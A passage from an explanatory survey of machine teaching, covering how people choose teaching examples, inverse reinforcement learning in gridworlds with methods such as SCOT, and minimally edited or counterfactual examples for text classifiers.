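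In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential, with a computer-checked proof. The bounds for teaching sets may still be true, but the argument for them no longer holds. Little changes in practice, since Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. The problem also remains NP-hard, because that result never depended on the hypothesis.

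### How people choose examples

People rarely start at the boundary when they teach. In 2011, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people to teach a humanoid robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant laid out photographs of objects along a ruler, from least to most graspable, wrote a label on the back of each card, and then showed cards to the robot. (The robot only followed movement with its gaze and learned nothing, but the participants did not know this.)

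In theory, two cards would have been enough, one from each side of the boundary. The participants used about eight on average, and none started near the boundary. Twenty began with the most graspable object and six with the least graspable. Most said afterwards that they had wanted to start with clear examples.

Zhu (2012), in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, reports a second experiment, in which 32 people taught a rule about lines. This time 56 percent began at the boundary:

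| Strategy | Graspable objects | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the boundary | 0% | 56% |
| Start with extreme cases, then move inward | 48% | 19% |
| Work from one end towards the other | 42% | 25% |
| Show only positive examples | 10% | 0% |

Zhu's explanation is that the lines differ in only one respect, while everyday objects differ in many. A squirrel is graspable, but also brown, furry and afraid of people. If the teacher labels a squirrel graspable and a slightly larger animal not graspable, the learner could attribute the difference to colour or temperament.

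This explanation rests on a simple model in which the learner considers one feature at a time, on a scale from 0 to 1, and picks at random among the thresholds that fit the examples. The true threshold is at 0.5 on the relevant feature, and the teacher controls only that feature. After one positive and one negative example, the thresholds that still fit on each irrelevant feature cover a third of the scale on average. If the examples are very close together on the relevant feature, almost no thresholds on that feature still fit, so the learner nearly always picks an irrelevant one and is wrong half the time.

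Examples further apart leave more thresholds on the relevant feature. Some of them are inaccurate, but most are better than a rule about colour. If $c$ is the total length of the surviving ranges on the irrelevant features, the best positive example has the value

$$a = \frac{\sqrt{c^2 + 2c} - c + 1}{2},$$

and the best negative example has the value $1 - a$. With no irrelevant features, $c$ is 0 and both examples belong at the boundary. With nine, $c$ is about 3 and the best values are about 0.94 and 0.06. The gain is modest: the expected error falls from 50 percent to about 44.

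More examples soon rule out the irrelevant features. After four positive and four negative examples, the chance that some threshold on a given irrelevant feature still fits them all is 1 in 35. By the fourth pair, the best values have moved closer together, to about 0.61 and 0.39. The participants who started with extreme cases also moved toward the boundary, although Khan and colleagues could not measure how many features people assumed the robot would notice.

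Zhu points out that a teacher who can control the irrelevant features needs only a single contrast pair that matches on all of them. This suggests that extreme examples are a good start for someone who has to pick from existing items, while contrast pairs are better for someone who can make or edit items.

Most people need to be told how to choose good teaching examples. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, had 160 people teach a simulated robot to recognise a type of cartoon face, such as an angry one, defined by particular features. Half received step-by-step instructions, based on the optimal teaching method, to show one angry face, then another with every irrelevant feature reversed, and then faces that differed from an angry one in a single relevant feature.

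Of the 80 people without instructions, 17 eventually gave a set of examples that only the intended rule fit, and only one did so with the fewest possible examples. With instructions, 41 of 80 did so, 17 of them with the fewest possible. At the point where an optimal teacher would have finished, the robot's average accuracy was 39 percent without instructions and 82 percent with them. The 39 percent understates how well the people without instructions taught, because the robot answered "not sure" unless every rule that still fit the examples gave the same answer, and "not sure" counted as a failure.

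Although 57 of the 80 participants reported no problems following the instructions, only 17 made no mistakes. In a second experiment, looser advice to show faces that were "almost" angry also helped, but less, partly because people didn't know how many examples to give.

A third experiment suggests that the most borderline examples aren't always the best ones to teach with. The learner labelled each photograph as a polar bear or another animal by copying the label of the most similar labelled photograph. One well-chosen photograph of each kind was enough for it to label all 50 correctly, but a program that looked for the most borderline photographs did not choose that pair first.

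Guidance can also improve people's labels. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) asked 20 novices to teach a robot arm to reach a point by scoring eight of its movements, the minimum its learning algorithm needed. Half practised with the ideal score shown next to their own. After this training, the error in the robot's path was 89 percent lower for this group, while the group without guidance showed no significant improvement.

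The guided group then scored movements for reaching a line, a task they had not practised with guidance. Their scores were 64 percent closer to the ideal than before the training. The robot's error fell by 70 percent, but the drop was not statistically significant ($p = 0.27$), so it is weak evidence that the benefit carries over to the robot's behaviour. The participants did not choose which movements to score, so the study did not test whether they would have picked good examples.

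### True examples that teach the wrong rule

A teacher who knows a learner's habits can also mislead it using only correct labels. *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (Dutz, Shao and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a simplified legal system. A high court decides cases by its own rule, and lower courts learn a rule from those decisions. A litigator wants the lower courts to follow a different rule, and can choose which cases to bring but cannot change how the high court decides them.

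Suppose the high court rules for the plaintiff when $3x + 4y$ is at least 10, and the lower courts learn like a support vector machine. The litigator brings a case at (3, 1), which wins, and one at (1, 1), which loses. Both decisions are correct, but the lower courts draw the boundary halfway between the two cases, at $x = 2$, and so learn to ignore $y$. With cases at (2, 2) and (2, 0) instead, they would learn to ignore $x$.

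Dutz and colleagues work out when this is possible. If the two boundaries cross, their directions must differ by less than 90 degrees, and no earlier decision may contradict the litigator's rule or lie exactly on its boundary. Two cases are then always enough if the litigator is free to bring any case. If the litigator must choose from a limited pool of real cases, some rules may be impossible to teach, but any rule that can be taught from the pool takes at most one more case than the number of features.

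The litigator may have to lose a case on purpose, because without a loss the lower courts would have no boundary between winning and losing cases. Suppose cases fall on a scale from 0 to 1, the high court rules for plaintiffs at 0.5 and above, and the lower courts copy the most similar earlier decision. A loss at 0.1 and a win at 0.5 put the lower courts' boundary at 0.3. Plaintiffs between 0.3 and 0.5 then win in the lower courts, although the high court would rule against them.

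The order of choices also matters, because a decision stays on the record. Dutz and colleagues give examples where the most useful next case makes the litigator's goal permanently unreachable, and others where any one case alone makes things worse but several together achieve the goal. For cases on a single scale, they give an efficient method for finding the best selection from a fixed pool.

They don't claim that real courts work this way, but a developer could make the same kind of selection by accident. If all her contrast pairs vary $x$ and keep $y$ fixed, she teaches the rule that ignores $y$, and checking the labels won't reveal the problem. Adding the request at (1, 3) to the training set can prevent this. The intended rule accepts that request, since $3 + 12$ is 15, but the rule that ignores $y$ rejects it, because it accepts only when $x$ is at least 2. A learner that fits all its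 examples then can't learn the rule that ignores $y$.

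## Teaching a gridworld agent what to value

Each example so far has been a single case with a label. An agent that acts over time, such as a household robot, is harder to teach this way, because a step that looks bad on its own may be part of the best route. Researchers often study such agents in *gridworlds*, small maps of square cells that an agent crosses one cell at a time.

The agent's current cell is its *state*, and each move it can make is an *action*. A *policy* specifies which action to take in every state. The *reward* gives each state a number, and the best policy is the one with the highest total. Most of this research assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, which are measured properties of a cell such as its colour:

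$$R(s) = w_1\,\phi_1(s) + \dots + w_k\,\phi_k(s).$$

Here $\phi_i(s)$ is the value of feature $i$ in state $s$, and $w_i$ is its weight. The learner knows the map and the features but not the weights, which it must infer from an expert's demonstrated paths. This is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward that explains good behaviour instead of finding good behaviour for a given reward, as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

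### What one choice shows

Suppose each white cell is worth −1, so that shorter routes are better, and each grey cell is worth an unknown amount $g$. A map has two exits. The route to the near exit crosses one grey cell and one white cell, for a total of $g - 1$. The route to the far exit crosses three white cells, for a total of −3. The expert walks to the far exit. If she chose the better route, then

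$$-3 \ge g - 1, \quad\text{so}\quad g \le -2.$$

On a second map the far exit is seven white cells away, and this time the expert crosses the grey cell. This implies $g - 1 \ge -7$, so $g \ge -6$. Together the two demonstrations show that $g$ is between −6 and −2.

If the white route has $n$ cells, the expert's choice changes at $g = 1 - n$, which is −3, −4 and −5 for routes of four, five and six cells. If the true value of $g$ is −3.4, the expert takes the white route when it has four cells but not when it has five, which shows that $g$ is between −4 and −3. These two maps are the boundary examples, like the requests at 69 and 70 in the chatbot case, and they make the first two demonstrations redundant.

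To narrow the range further, the teacher needs maps with more grey cells on the short route. If the short route has two grey cells and one white, and the alternative has eight white cells, the expert stays on the short route, so $2g - 1 \ge -8$ and $g \ge -3.5$. If the short route has three grey cells and one white, and the alternative has eleven white cells, she takes the alternative, so $3g - 1 \le -11$ and $g \le -3.33$. This precision matters only if the agent will meet such maps. If the short route always has one grey cell and one white, $g = -3.1$ and $g = -3.9$ lead to the same choices on every map.

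The same reasoning works for any number of features. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the list of feature totals the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the expert's policy. (Later steps usually count for less, with each step multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1.) If the expert takes action $a$ when she could have taken $b$, then

$$w \cdot \bigl(\mu(s,a) - \mu(s,b)\bigr) \ge 0.$$

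Each choice puts a linear constraint on the weights, ruling out all weights on one side of a flat boundary. On the first map, the totals are 3 white and 0 grey against 1 white and 1 grey, so the constraint is $2w_{\text{white}} - w_{\text{grey}} \ge 0$. This gives $g \le -2$ when white cells are worth −1.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that multiplying every reward by the same positive number only changes the units. Rewards of −1 for white cells and −3 for grey cells lead to the same choices as −2 and −6, so the example could set white cells to −1.

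They also show that adding a constant to every state's reward changes nothing in their setting, because the agent keeps collecting rewards forever and gets the same bonus whatever it does. The constant does matter when the agent can exit. If we add 2 to every cell, a white cell is worth +1, and the agent does best by never leaving.

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration. The learner therefore has to exclude it by assumption.

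The rest of the ambiguity comes from the choice of environment. Both −2.5 and −5.5 fit the first two maps but lead to different behaviour on other maps. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can design the environments freely needs only a small number of them to remove this kind of ambiguity. With a fixed source of data, the ambiguity may never go away. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what demonstrations and comparisons leave undetermined even with unlimited data, and how much this matters for different uses of the reward.

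### Finding a small set of demonstrations

Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the fewest demonstrations that teach a policy. They start from the policy's *behavioural equivalence class*, the set of all rewards under which it is optimal. Each action the policy does not choose adds one constraint on the reward weights, and the class contains the weights that satisfy every constraint. Demonstrations form a complete teaching set if their constraints leave exactly this class.

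Their smallest example has six cells in two rows of three. The exit is at the top left, with a grey cell beside it in the top middle. From the top right corner, the best policy goes down and around through the bottom row. With a discount factor of 0.9, this policy is optimal whenever

$$w_{\text{white}} \le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad w_{\text{grey}} \le 2.539\,w_{\text{white}}.$$

If white cells are worth −1, grey cells must be worth −2.539 or less. Without discounting, the limit would be −3, so a learner that assumes the wrong discount factor draws the boundary in the wrong place. One path from the top right corner gives both constraints. A path from the bottom right corner is much less useful because the routes through and around the grey cell are equally long from there, so it shows only that grey is no better than white.

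Cakmak and Lopes proposed an earlier method in 2012. It repeatedly adds the demonstration that most shrinks the volume of weights that still fit the demonstrations. It estimates this volume by drawing random weights and counting how many satisfy the constraints.

Brown and Niekum found that this method can stop too early when two actions are equally good. Suppose $g$ is exactly −2 on the first map, so the two routes tie, and the teacher demonstrates both. Together, the two constraints fix the grey weight at exactly twice the white weight. If the maps also have red cells, the weight of red can still be anything, so the weights that fit form a flat sheet. A flat sheet has no volume, so the method measures zero uncertainty and stops before teaching anything about red. Brown and Niekum add that random sampling estimates volumes badly when there are many features, and that a small volume does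 not guarantee good behaviour.

Their own method, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), avoids volumes:

1. Compute the teacher's optimal policy and the feature totals for every action.
2. List the constraints that define the behavioural equivalence class.
3. Remove the redundant ones, such as $g \le -2$ when $g \le -3$ is also on the list.
4. Generate candidate demonstrations from each starting state and work out which constraints each one shows.
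5. Keep choosing the demonstration that covers the most uncovered constraints, until none are left.

Step 5 applies the greedy set-cover method from the teaching of yes-or-no rules to a list of constraints instead of a list of wrong rules. The teacher can't eliminate wrong rewards one by one because there are infinitely many, but a finite map has only finitely many constraints.

Brown and Niekum state that SCOT approximates the minimum number of demonstrations with a ratio of $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent. But this ratio guarantees that, for a fixed number of demonstrations, the greedy method covers at least 63 percent as many constraints as the best choice would. The ratio can't describe the size of a complete set, since no complete set is smaller than the smallest one. For the size of a complete set, the greedy method has only the logarithmic guarantee mentioned earlier. Both guarantees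 assume demonstrations without errors and a learner that treats each demonstrated choice as a constraint.

In the main experiment, each demonstration was a single choice in a single state. The results are averages over 20 random maps of 9 by 9 cells with eight features:

| Method | Choices shown | States with a wrong action | Reward lost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume method, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 31.4% | 1.539 | 568 s |
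| Volume method, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 0.555 | 10,291 s |
| SCOT without step 3 | 66.7 | 0.6% | 0.001 | 12 s |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 0.001 | 1 s |
| Random choices | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0.015 | 0 s |

The volume method showed too few choices, even with nearly three hours per map. Random selection is the more useful comparison because it showed about as many choices as SCOT. The learner taught with randomly selected choices took a wrong action in 10 percent of states but lost only 0.015 in reward, so most of these mistakes must have had little effect on reward. As in the chatbot case, careful selection mattered most for the remaining errors.

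Brown and Niekum also used SCOT as a benchmark for algorithms that choose where to request a demonstration. The best one requested demonstrations in the state where it could lose the most reward if its current guess was wrong, and it performed nearly as well as SCOT. Another requested them where the choice of action was most uncertain, and it did no better than random selection.

### Learners that assume they are being taught

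A standard learner asks only whether a demonstration would be a good path under a given reward. Brown and Niekum built one, called BIO-IRL, that also asks whether the demonstration would be a good choice for *teaching* that reward. For each candidate reward $R$, it runs SCOT to find what an ideal teacher would have shown, and measures how much more or less informative the actual demonstrations $D$ are. It then scores the reward by

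$$P(D \mid R) \;\propto\; e^{-\lambda\,\cdot\,\text{gap}(D,R)} \prod_{(s,a)\in D} P(a \mid s, R),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the learner believes that its teacher chose well. With $\lambda = 0$ it is a standard learner.

In the grey-cell example, suppose the expert shows only the white route with three cells. A standard learner infers that $g$ is −2 or less but cannot distinguish −2.5 from −10. BIO-IRL would favour values near −2, because a teacher with $g = -10$ would have shown a much longer detour. In a simulated task with 50 random rewards, BIO-IRL needed fewer demonstrations than the standard method to learn which of four bins a ball should go in. SCOT chose those demonstrations, so BIO-IRL's assumption about the teacher was correct by design.

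*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2016) found in two experiments that people behave differently when they teach. It also found that standard learning algorithms benefit from such demonstrations. These findings don't mean that a learner should assume it is being taught.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate the risk with a robot that must learn whether it may walk on grass. The robot knows that pavement is always allowed and sees a person take the pavement. If grass is allowed, a person who is just walking is equally likely to take either surface, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass. If the robot starts out undecided and assumes the person is just walking, it puts the chance that grass is allowed at one in three. If it assumes the person is teaching, it concludes that grass is forbidden, which may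 be wrong.

They prove that this risk is uneven. A robot that takes a teacher's behaviour literally always does at least as well as one that looks for lessons in ordinary behaviour. This follows because a literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary person, and no robot does better than the literal one with an ordinary person.

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on data from Ho and colleagues. Sixty people had moved through a gridworld with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points, giving eight possible reward functions. Some participants just earned points, while others knew a learner would see their path. The literal robot did slightly better even with the people who were trying to teach, but the difference was not statistically significant.

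One reason is that the model of a teaching person fitted only 70 percent of the people who were meant to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of people, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because at 90 percent the robot that expected teaching would still have beaten the literal one. The participants must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify.

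### Demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops

A teacher can do more than demonstrate a path. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, analyse four kinds of feedback. Assuming a teacher who makes no mistakes, they turn all four into linear constraints on the weights:

| Feedback | What the teacher does | What it shows |
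|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Walks a best path | Each action on the path is at least as good as every alternative |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two paths | One path is at least as good as the other |
| Correction | Improves a path the agent took | The new path is at least as good as the old one from the same start |
| Emergency stop | Halts the agent partway | Staying put is at least as good as carrying on |

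With five queries of each kind, demonstrations narrowed down the reward most and emergency stops least. A demonstration has an advantage per query because it contains many choices, while a query of any other kind gives only one constraint. With four possible actions in each cell, a ten-step path can give up to 30 constraints, though many may be redundant.

With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow down the reward most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. For example, suppose a map has three exits, and the routes to them cross three white cells, one grey and one white cell, and seven white cells. With $g = -3.4$, the routes are worth −3, −4.4 and −7. The expert always demonstrates the first route, which shows that $g \le -2$, and repeating the demonstration adds no information. A comparison can rank the other two routes. The route with the grey cell is better than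 the one with seven white cells, so $g \ge -6$, a bound that previously took a second map to find.

Corrections can also rank two poor routes, but only if both routes start from the same cell. Emergency stops are even more limited because they compare a path with a shortened version of itself, so they provide no information about features absent from the path.

The proof that comparisons are strictly better assumes that they add at least one ranking that the other feedback doesn't already imply. It also leaves out ties. If two routes tie for best, demonstrating both determines the relative value of white and grey, while a comparison that needs a clear winner can't use that pair.

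In practice the advantage may take many queries to appear. Larian and colleagues tested budgets from 1 to 20 queries on one small map with two features, choosing the feedback at random. Demonstrations left the smallest range of rewards at every budget, and comparisons came close only at 15 or more queries. The result for unlimited queries also requires perfect judgements, even about pairs that are almost equal.

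### Why one map may not be enough

Suppose every route on a map starts on the same grey cell and can't return to it. Every route's total then includes the grey cell's reward, $g$, so $g$ cancels out when routes are compared. Feedback from this map can't show whether $g$ is −1 or −100. The teacher needs another map, where the agent can avoid the grey cell.

Larian and colleagues prove a general version. Each pair of possible paths in an environment has a difference in feature totals. If a second environment allows a difference that no combination of the first environment's differences can reproduce, some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the first environment but fails in the second.

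Even a map that gives some information about grey cells may leave a wide range of possible rewards. The first map in this section shows that $g \le -2$, but demonstrating every best path on it would not set a lower limit. Larian and colleagues drew 200 random six-cell layouts and worked out which rewards fitted all the best paths in each. Some layouts left a narrow range of rewards, while others, typically those with more grey cells, left a much wider one.

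Their teaching algorithm, HSCOT, extends SCOT to several maps. It first lists every constraint that any available map could provide, and greedily chooses maps until the chosen ones can provide them all. It then greedily chooses pieces of feedback within those maps until it has covered the whole list.

They tested HSCOT on two sets of 50 maps, one of 6 by 6 gridworlds and one where the agent had to reach a goal without touching lava. In each of ten runs, they held back ten maps and taught the learner on the rest. On the held-out gridworld maps, the learner lost no reward with any of the four kinds of feedback, and on the lava maps it lost almost none. A baseline that spread the same number of queries at random over the training maps lost more in every case. HSCOT also used slightly fewer maps than the baseline. With demonstrations in the gridworld, for example, it used an average of 4.3 maps,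 compared with 5.2 for the baseline.

Emergency stops were the weakest kind of feedback. In a map-by-map breakdown of the lava task, the average loss was 0.188 with emergency stops and zero with the other three kinds. With random queries on the lava maps, however, emergency stops did better than comparisons. People stop the agent when it is about to enter lava, the worst mistake it can make, while two random paths rarely differ in whether they touch lava. How well feedback works therefore depends on the cases it covers as well as its type.

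The teacher in these experiments knew the true reward and every training map, and the same generator produced the training and held-out maps. The results therefore show that a reward taught on a few well-chosen maps can carry over to similar ones. The experiments did not test maps with a new kind of terrain.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that two suitably different environments are enough to determine the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simple test for whether a particular set of environments is different enough.

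Two environments can be enough because these results assume an expert who chooses somewhat at random but takes better routes more often. How often she takes a route shows how much better it is. If she takes the white route on the first map 80 percent of the time, and her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the white route must be better by about 1.4, so $-3 - (g - 1) = 1.4$ and $g = -3.4$. One map gives the exact value of $g$, whereas a perfect expert's choice would show only that $g \le -2$. But the learner has to see many choices and know how random the expert is. If the difference between routes affected her choices only half as much, the same 80 percent would mean that $g = -4.8$.

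Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments, again with a partly random expert. The learner first requests demonstrations in each environment in turn to get a rough estimate, then always picks the environment that would add the most information about the reward. This took as little as a fifth of the demonstrations needed by the methods they compared it with. They prove that the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ rounds, however many environments are available.

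### When the learner lacks a feature

All the constraints in this section assume that the learner can see the features that matter. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) shows how a perfect demonstration can fail when the learner can't see them. Five cells in a row are worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The best policy goes right and then moves back and forth between the last two cells, for an average of 0.75 per step. But the learner can see only whether it is in the middle cell, and it tries to visit that cell as often as the teacher does. It can match the teacher's visits equally well by going left and moving back and forth between the first two cells, which earns an average of −0.75 per step.

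In this case the teacher can reduce the damage by showing a worse policy. If she moves back and forth between the third and fourth cells, she earns only 0.25 per step, but the worst policy that matches hers earns −0.25.

Haug and colleagues measure the danger with a quantity called *teaching risk*:

$$\rho = \max_{v} \; w^* \cdot v,$$

where $w^*$ is the list of true weights, scaled to length 1, and $v$ ranges over all changes in the features of length at most 1 that the learner can't see. The risk is 0 if the learner sees everything relevant to the reward. In the five-cell example it is 1, the maximum, because the only cell the learner recognises is worth nothing.

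More demonstrations don't lower the teaching risk, but a new feature, such as an extra sensor on a robot, can. In tests on 20 by 20 maps, adding the available feature that most reduced the risk worked better than adding features at random. Many learners with a high risk still performed well, so a high risk means the worst case could be bad but doesn't predict failure.

### When the reward is not a simple sum

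Even when the learner sees every feature, a weighted sum of those features may not be able to express the reward. *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* (Yengera, Devidze et al., 2021) uses a simulated road where driving in the car-pool lane is worth +1, or −5 if police are present. If police are present along both lanes, a weighted sum adds the same amount to each lane, so it can't make the driver prefer the car-pool lane when police are absent and avoid it when they are present.

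A combined feature, "car-pool lane with police present", would solve this. Brown and Niekum say the linear assumption is not restrictive, since features can be any function of the state. But then someone has to know which combinations matter before teaching begins. Yengera and colleagues gave their learner a squared term, which lets it represent interactions between features.

Their learner also differed from SCOT's in that it adjusted its weights slightly after each demonstration instead of storing constraints, so one pass through a complete set was not enough to teach it. They compared a teacher that gave SCOT's set and then random demonstrations with one that monitored the learner and chose paths that were likely under the teacher's policy but unlikely under the learner's. The adaptive teacher did consistently better. It also returned to tasks the learner had already mastered when performance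 on them slipped.

### When the teacher makes mistakes

If the expert sometimes takes a poor route, constraints that assume every route is optimal can exclude the true reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) loosen each constraint by a stated limit on how far the demonstrator may fall short of the best policy. With a limit of 1 point, the range that the first two grey-cell demonstrations allow for $g$ widens from between −6 and −2 to between −7 and −1.

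Kim and colleagues prove that several poor demonstrators can together teach as much as a good one, provided that they cover enough different behaviour and the declared limits are nearly exact. Suppose a demonstrator takes the route through seven white cells when the true $g$ is −3.4. The grey route is worth −4.4, so she falls short by 2.6. If the learner knows that she falls short by at most 2.6, it can work out that

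$$-7 \ge (g - 1) - 2.6, \quad\text{so}\quad g \le -3.4,$$

and the limit is the true value itself. A looser figure of 5 would show only that $g \le -1$. A figure of 2 would imply that $g \le -4$, which excludes the truth.

The learner can't get these figures from the demonstrations alone. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that it is generally impossible to infer both what a person values and how her actions depart from those values. Someone who walks through seven white cells to avoid one grey cell may strongly dislike grey, or she may have misjudged the distance.

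## Minimally edited examples for text classifiers

Nobody can list every feature that might matter in ordinary text, as a teacher can in a gridworld, but a writer can change one detail and leave the rest alone. In an early use of this approach, Winston (1970), in *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, taught a computer program to recognise arches built from toy blocks. Some of the examples were *near misses*, which fail to be arches for a single reason.

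In a later lecture at MIT, Winston went through the steps. The teacher first shows the program an arch, made of two upright blocks with a third resting on top. The program forms a description of the arch but can't tell which parts of it matter. The teacher then shows a similar arrangement, labeled as not an arch, in which the uprights no longer support the third block. Nothing else in the description has changed, so the program replaces "support" with "must support". In the next near miss the two uprights touch, and the program adds "must not touch". A positive example can remove a requirement in the same way. An arch with a red top instead of a white one shows that the top need not be white.

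A heap of blocks isn't an arch either, but the program would learn little from it. The heap differs from an arch in several ways at once, so the program couldn't tell which difference mattered. The refund request that broke both limits had the same problem.

But Winston's program had an advantage over text classifiers, which usually get only the words. The program's descriptions listed how the blocks related to each other and left out their height, material and surface marks, so somebody had already decided what could matter.

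### Contrast sets as tests

A classifier can score well on a test for the wrong reasons if the test has the same gaps as the training data. SNLI is a large dataset for *language inference*, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where the second sentence follows. A classifier can learn to rule out "follows" whenever "cat" appears and still score well on a test with the same gap.

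Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed having experts edit a test example in small ways that usually change the correct answer. The near-copies form a *contrast set*. A classifier is *consistent* on a set if it gets every example right, including the original.

One of their sets tests parsers, which work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" describes the talks. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. The parser they tested got both sentences right in only 17.3 percent of such pairs. That isn't much better than a parser that ignored everything after "with", which would get half the individual sentences right but no complete pair.

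Model scores fell on the edited examples in all ten datasets, by between 5 and 26 points. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.8 percent on the originals to 84.2 percent on the edited versions. People scored about 94 percent on both, so the edited reviews were not much harder to understand.

A contrast set can show that a classifier's boundary is wrong, but it can't confirm that the boundary is right, because nobody can label every text close to the original. Gardner and colleagues kept the edited texts out of the training data, since a classifier trained on them might learn new shortcuts from the edits.

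### Edited examples as training data

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, added edited examples to the training data. They paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Original examples combined with such edits are called *counterfactually augmented data*.

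The edits were meant to stop classifiers from relying on words that merely correlate with a label. A simple classifier trained on the original reviews associated "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones. Editors rarely change these words, so when the training set includes both versions of a horror review, "horror" appears once with each label and no longer predicts either.

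The table gives accuracy in percent for a support vector machine (SVM) and for BERT, a language model from 2018:

| Training reviews | SVM, original tests | SVM, edited tests | BERT, original tests | BERT, edited tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 originals and their edits | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

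The gains on edited tests are hard to interpret because the same pool of workers, following the same instructions, wrote both the training and test edits. Some of the improvement could come from the classifier learning the editors' habits. BERT distinguished edited reviews from originals 77 percent of the time.

The edits also helped on text from other sources, which is a better test of training data. With equal amounts of training data, BERT's accuracy on Amazon product reviews was 85.1 percent when that data included the edits and 80.0 percent when it didn't. The edits raised accuracy by about four points on both Twitter posts and Yelp reviews.

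### The comparison with equal amounts of ordinary data

The result did not carry over to language inference. Kaushik and colleagues had edited about 1,700 SNLI pairs in four ways each, which gave 8,300 pairs in total. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on three datasets:

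- the 8,300 original and edited pairs
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, in five different random samples
- the 1,700 original pairs alone

They tested the models on MNLI, a language-inference dataset that draws on a wider range of texts. Models trained on the edited dataset did better than those trained on the 1,700 originals, so the edits helped. But they did no better than models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

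One likely reason is that edited copies repeat most of the original wording. The edited dataset contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an equally large set of ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues also cite evidence that crowd workers take about as long to edit an example as to write a new one. If so, a developer with a fixed budget gains nothing by paying for edits instead of new examples.

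Models trained on the edited dataset did worse on one test than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone, even though the edited dataset includes all of those originals. The test adds "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair, which introduces a "not" without changing the correct answer.

### How a relevant feature can come to look irrelevant

One explanation, from Joshi and He (2021) in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, is that adding an edited copy weakens the link between the label and every feature the editor left unchanged, whether or not that feature is relevant.

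Suppose the first sentence of a pair says that two children are eating a pizza. Whether the second sentence follows depends on both its number and its verb:

| Second sentence | Does it follow? |
|---|---|
| Two children are eating something | yes |
| Two children are drinking something | no |
| Three children are eating something | no |

If the editor changes only the verb, the training data contains only the first two rows. Both rows include "two" but have different answers, so the number seems to make no difference. The rule "only the verb matters" fits both rows but gets the third one wrong, so adding the third row eliminates that rule. The total of three matches Goldman and Kearns's count for a policy with two requirements.

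The contrast pair in this example only fails to teach that the number matters. But edits can also remove a relevant feature that the learner would otherwise have used. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let there be two relevant features,

$$A = 0.6\,y + \text{noise}, \qquad B = 0.8\,y + \text{noise},$$

with independent noise of variance 1. A linear model fitted by least squares gives $A$ a weight of 0.3 and $B$ a weight of 0.4. Now add an edited copy of every example, with the label reversed and $A$ shifted to match, but $B$ unchanged. The average product of $B$ and the label is 0.8 in the originals and −0.8 in the copies, so over the whole dataset it is

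$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.8) = 0.$$

$A$ and $B$ are also no longer correlated, so the model's weight on $B$, the stronger of the two relevant features, drops to zero.

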